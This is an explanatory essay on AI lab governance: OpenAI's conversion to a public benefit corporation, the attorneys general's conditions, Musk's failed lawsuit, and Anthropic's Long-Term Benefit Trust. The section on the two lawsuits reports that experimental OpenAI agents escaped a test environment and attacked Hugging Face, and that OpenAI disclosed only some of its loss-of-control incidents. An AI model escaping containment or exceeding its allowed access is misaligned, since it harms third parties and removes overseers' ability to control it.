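In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have held shares but given up control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had authority over its charitable assets. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

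The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. By OpenAI's figures at the time, the foundation held about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation also received the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

OpenAI no longer limits investors' returns. The nonprofit would have received everything above the old limits, but now it owns about a quarter of the company instead. It therefore does better than under the old arrangement if OpenAI is merely very successful, and probably worse if AGI produces the almost unlimited wealth the founders had in mind. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Issuing new shares reduces the nonprofit's percentage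 but not its control, because a special class of shares gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

Delaware's attorney general attached conditions to the change. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or halt its release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and the foundation had a year to find at least one more director who sat only on the foundation's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

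California reached its own agreement with OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta won commitments that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, put safety first and stay in California, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The agreement is binding, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report.

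On paper this is stronger than the 2019 arrangement, because two public officials can now object if OpenAI weakens it. But almost the same people sit on the foundation's and the company's boards, so if the foundation needed to dismiss the company's directors, most of its own directors would be voting to dismiss themselves. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project has asked Bonta to check, before OpenAI goes public, whether the foundation is independent enough and whether it is keeping to the agreement.

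### The two lawsuits

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had misused his donations and broken their promises to him by pursuing profit. The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims.

The time limit for suing was three years, and the jury found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict removed a threat to the restructuring, but Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. Musk told his followers that he would appeal,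 PBS reported.

The California Attorney General, one of the officials who had cleared the restructuring, brought the second case. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued the foundation and the company on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory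 has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He could bring the same claims against a company that had never been a charity, so the suit does not depend on the 2025 conditions. He wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders would matter much more than the penalties.

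The foundation's safety committee had been in place for nine months when the attack happened. Its power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee could have demanded tighter controls on the tests, but only if it had known they were needed. According to the state, OpenAI itself did not realise it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face reported the attack.

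## Did dependence on large companies cause the failures?

Olson argues that safeguards failed at both DeepMind and OpenAI because the laboratories depended on large companies. Building AGI takes money and computing power that very few companies can supply, and whoever supplies them gains decisive influence over the laboratory. The supplier wants profit and growth, so safeguards fail once they threaten the technology's commercial value. Olson told Hendrix that Hassabis and Altman had to let their humanitarian goals "fade into the background" to get the funding. She thought this may always have been "the inevitable outcome" in the world as it is.

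Management scholars call this mechanism resource dependence and have studied it for decades. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that a supplier's hold over an organisation depends on how badly the organisation needs the resource, how freely the supplier can withhold it, and whether anyone else can provide it. Olson shows that both laboratories badly needed money, but she says less about whether they could have found it elsewhere.

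### Other sources of money

The $5 billion in outside pledges that Mallaby describes could not have freed DeepMind on its own, because Google owned all of DeepMind's shares and could refuse to sell them at any price. The founders could have resigned and started again with the pledges, but they would have had to leave their code behind and persuade their staff to follow. Dependence explains why they sold the company in 2014, but Google's ownership explains more of what happened afterward.

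Outside money might also have run out quickly as costs rose. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic has signed commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year from the end of September 2026, nearly fifty times the $1.5 billion a year in Google's term sheet. Olson is therefore right that a laboratory must deal with very large companies if it wants to stay at the front.

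An AI lab need not depend on a single large company. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft all sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. In November 2023, by contrast, OpenAI had only one cloud provider, Microsoft.

### How money became influence

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, and the staff who pressed for Altman's return had shares to sell. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes his return to an employee revolt and heavy investor pressure, and notes that people still dispute what happened inside the company.

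Olson could answer that the employees' threat worked because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Without that offer, more than seven hundred people would have had to split up among rival companies or find backers for a new one. This is a good answer, but it changes the explanation. The pressure on the board came from everyone whose wealth depended on OpenAI's valuation, including its employees, and a different cloud provider would not have removed it.

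### What the suppliers wanted

Google and Facebook both made most of their money from advertising, but Page accepted the ethics board that Zuckerberg refused. A company interested only in quick profit would not have accepted the board or then covered DeepMind's losses for years, as Google did.

One reply is that Page gave up nothing by making his promise while AGI was remote, that Google dropped the board after a single meeting, and that the losses were an investment. But this reply can explain almost anything, since it lets us dismiss any concession as minor and attribute any refusal to greed. A simpler explanation is that Pichai replaced Page, a change DeepMind's founders had no say in. Page also wanted AGI for its own sake, which gave him a reason to keep control of it whether or not it made money.

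### Whether commercial value was the trigger

Some of the timing fits Olson's account well. Google withdrew its offer to make DeepMind an Alphabet company as DeepMind's research became more useful to Google's business, and OpenAI dropped the limit on investors' returns when the company had become enormously valuable. The ethics board fits less well, because Google gave it up in about 2015, when DeepMind had little to sell. Google can only have been protecting value it expected later.

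Nonprofit control of OpenAI is the clearest exception. Investors would have gained from its removal, but it survived the 2025 restructuring because two attorneys general had authority over the charity's assets. Its survival is evidence against the claim that the failures were inevitable, though it may still prove weak in a crisis.

Weak drafting explains part of what happened at DeepMind, because it left the ethics board without agreed members or a clear enforcer. In 2014 the founders had a rival bidder, and they were never in a stronger position to insist on named members and an outsider with the right to go to court. Olson could say that a dependent company has to sign whatever its buyer will accept, but that applies to the later negotiations, when Google already owned DeepMind.

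Conflicts of interest explain less, since Google could have replaced Musk. The founders' wish to be first explains more, and Olson includes it in her account. A laboratory content to study AI on a modest budget could have lived on donations, as OpenAI did at first. The founders' ambitions cost more than donations could cover, so they came to depend on large companies. They defend their ambition by arguing that a laboratory that falls behind has no influence over the AGI somebody else builds. Anthropic now makes a similar case to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow down alone. Anthropic's largest suppliers hold non-voting shares, so competition can push a laboratory forward even when no supplier controls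 it.

The OpenAI directors' own conduct also mattered, because they gave staff almost no reasons for firing Altman. Better reasons might not have stopped a revolt by people with so much money at stake. But the directors could not keep even their own majority together, as Sutskever changed sides within three days.

### Changing one thing at a time

Imagining each story with a single feature altered helps to separate these explanations, because they predict different outcomes.

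| Change | If dependence was the main cause | If something else was |
|---|---|---|
| Google's term sheet with DeepMind is binding | Google delays, or reopens the deal when DeepMind needs more money | Weak drafting: DeepMind separates and its trustees take office |
| OpenAI's staff have no share sale pending | Altman returns anyway, because Microsoft can still withhold computing | Staff wealth: fewer people sign the letter and the board holds out |
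| OpenAI has many small investors and no large one | Nobody can hire the whole staff or cut off computing, so the board holds out | The board's conduct: staff still rebel against a decision that nobody explained |

A binding term sheet would probably have got DeepMind out of Google for a time. The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement was also a signed contract and achieved nothing, but the term sheet would have created a separate company whose directors could sue for their money. At the spending levels that followed ChatGPT, however, $15 billion would not have lasted ten years, and DeepMind would have had to bargain again, with Google the obvious lender. The 2021 attempt failed because the term sheet was not drafted to be binding, but DeepMind's dependence on a large company might have made any success temporary.

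Cancelling the share sale would have changed less. OpenAI's employees would still have held valuable stakes, but with no payment due in weeks, some might have waited to hear the directors' reasons. Microsoft could still have withheld its cloud credits, so Altman would probably still have returned, but later.

The case in which many small investors replaced Microsoft is the hardest to judge, because Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers, which new investors would not have replaced. Small shareholders also don't necessarily protect a company's mission better than a large one does. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described an "amoral drift" in which small shareholders sell to a bidder who will abandon a company's scruples, since each knows that refusing alone would not change the outcome. OpenAI's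 employees also held small stakes, and within five days they overturned the board's decision to fire Sam Altman.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to take money from large companies without giving them control. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement, calls the arrangement an experiment. The trustees hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, now four of seven. They also receive notice of actions that could significantly change the company. They choose their own successors, so neither investors nor management can fill the Trust with allies.

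In November 2026, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). This comes close to the altered case of many small investors, except that these investors have little say. Anthropic's seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and decides the other three board seats. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns them they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. The founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

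Amazon owns about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote. Zinner points out that suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent, but says this doesn't show that anyone has used those rights to apply pressure. Anthropic is also less exposed than OpenAI was in 2023. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale, from which Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion more. The total is more than three times what it owes in the coming year. However, cash does not guarantee a supply of chips, which only a few companies make.

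The Trust has several weaknesses:

- It cannot run the company. The prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop a dangerous release, they would have to rely on the directors they had chosen, or replace them.
- Employees can settle one of its appointments. A board committee can reject the Trust's choice for one designated seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the matter to a staff vote, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains. At OpenAI, staff with shares were the people who defeated the board.
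- Shareholders may be able to change it. Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found no such override in the company's charter before the share sale and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

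The missing agreement matters because outsiders need to read it to learn who, if anyone, can sue the trustees for neglecting their duty. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue. But Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who helped design the arrangement, explains that these trustees serve a purpose and not a group of beneficiaries. DeepMind's ethics agreement also left outsiders unable to tell who, if anyone, could enforce it.

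The Trust also lacked a board majority in October 2026. One of its four seats was empty, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. This vacancy helped management, whereas the empty seats on OpenAI's board had helped its directors dismiss Altman.

Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained by then. Those who had left included Paul Christiano, founder of the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center. The newer trustees are Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Eminent trustees may be harder to intimidate, but they will depend on others to tell them when a model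 is dangerous, much as DeepMind's health reviewers depended on DeepMind.

The Trust has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it removing one or overruling the founders. Before the share sale, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked, and the complaint is still fair. Sharma (2026), in Fortune's *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a sensible test: whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Until Anthropic passes a test like this, it is evidence that a laboratory can raise vast sums without selling votes to its suppliers, but not that its safeguard will hold.

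### Regulation from outside

Olson puts more hope in governments than in better company charters. She told Hendrix that the European Union's AI Act was "quite promising", though vague, and that breaking up Google might limit its power. She dismissed fines as a cost of doing business. Facebook's share price rose after a $5 billion penalty. She calculated that the six largest technology companies gained $8 trillion in market value in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

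The break-up has not happened. In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the judge in the American search case, declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. A sale would have done little for DeepMind, which would have stayed inside Google. Competition policy could make it harder for a large company to buy the next DeepMind, but it would also keep more laboratories competing, and the wish to stay ahead of rivals was one of the pressures that weakened the safeguards. The AI Act has progressed further, and its timetable allows the European Commission to start fining makers of general-purpose AI models in August 2026, although Olson's doubts about fines apply here too.

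In the United States, the government has chosen self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised robust internal controls and an independent external auditor. A committee of each company's own board will evaluate the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

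Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. The accord therefore provides more information without giving any outsider the power to stop anyone. How much it achieves will depend on who elects each board. At Anthropic, the committee will belong to a board whose majority the Trust has the right to elect. At Google, the committee will answer to the company's shareholders, which leaves DeepMind in roughly the same position as in 2021. Görgen also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, to start by early 2027.

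Olson's argument about dependence also applies to governments. She described to Hendrix an "almost strange level of dependency" on Silicon Valley among lawmakers, and recalled a senator asking Altman at a hearing whether he would like to be the regulator. If needing a company's technology makes people reluctant to restrain it, officials may be no firmer than the founders were. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are evidence that officials can be firmer, because they had legal authority over OpenAI's charity and needed nothing from the company.
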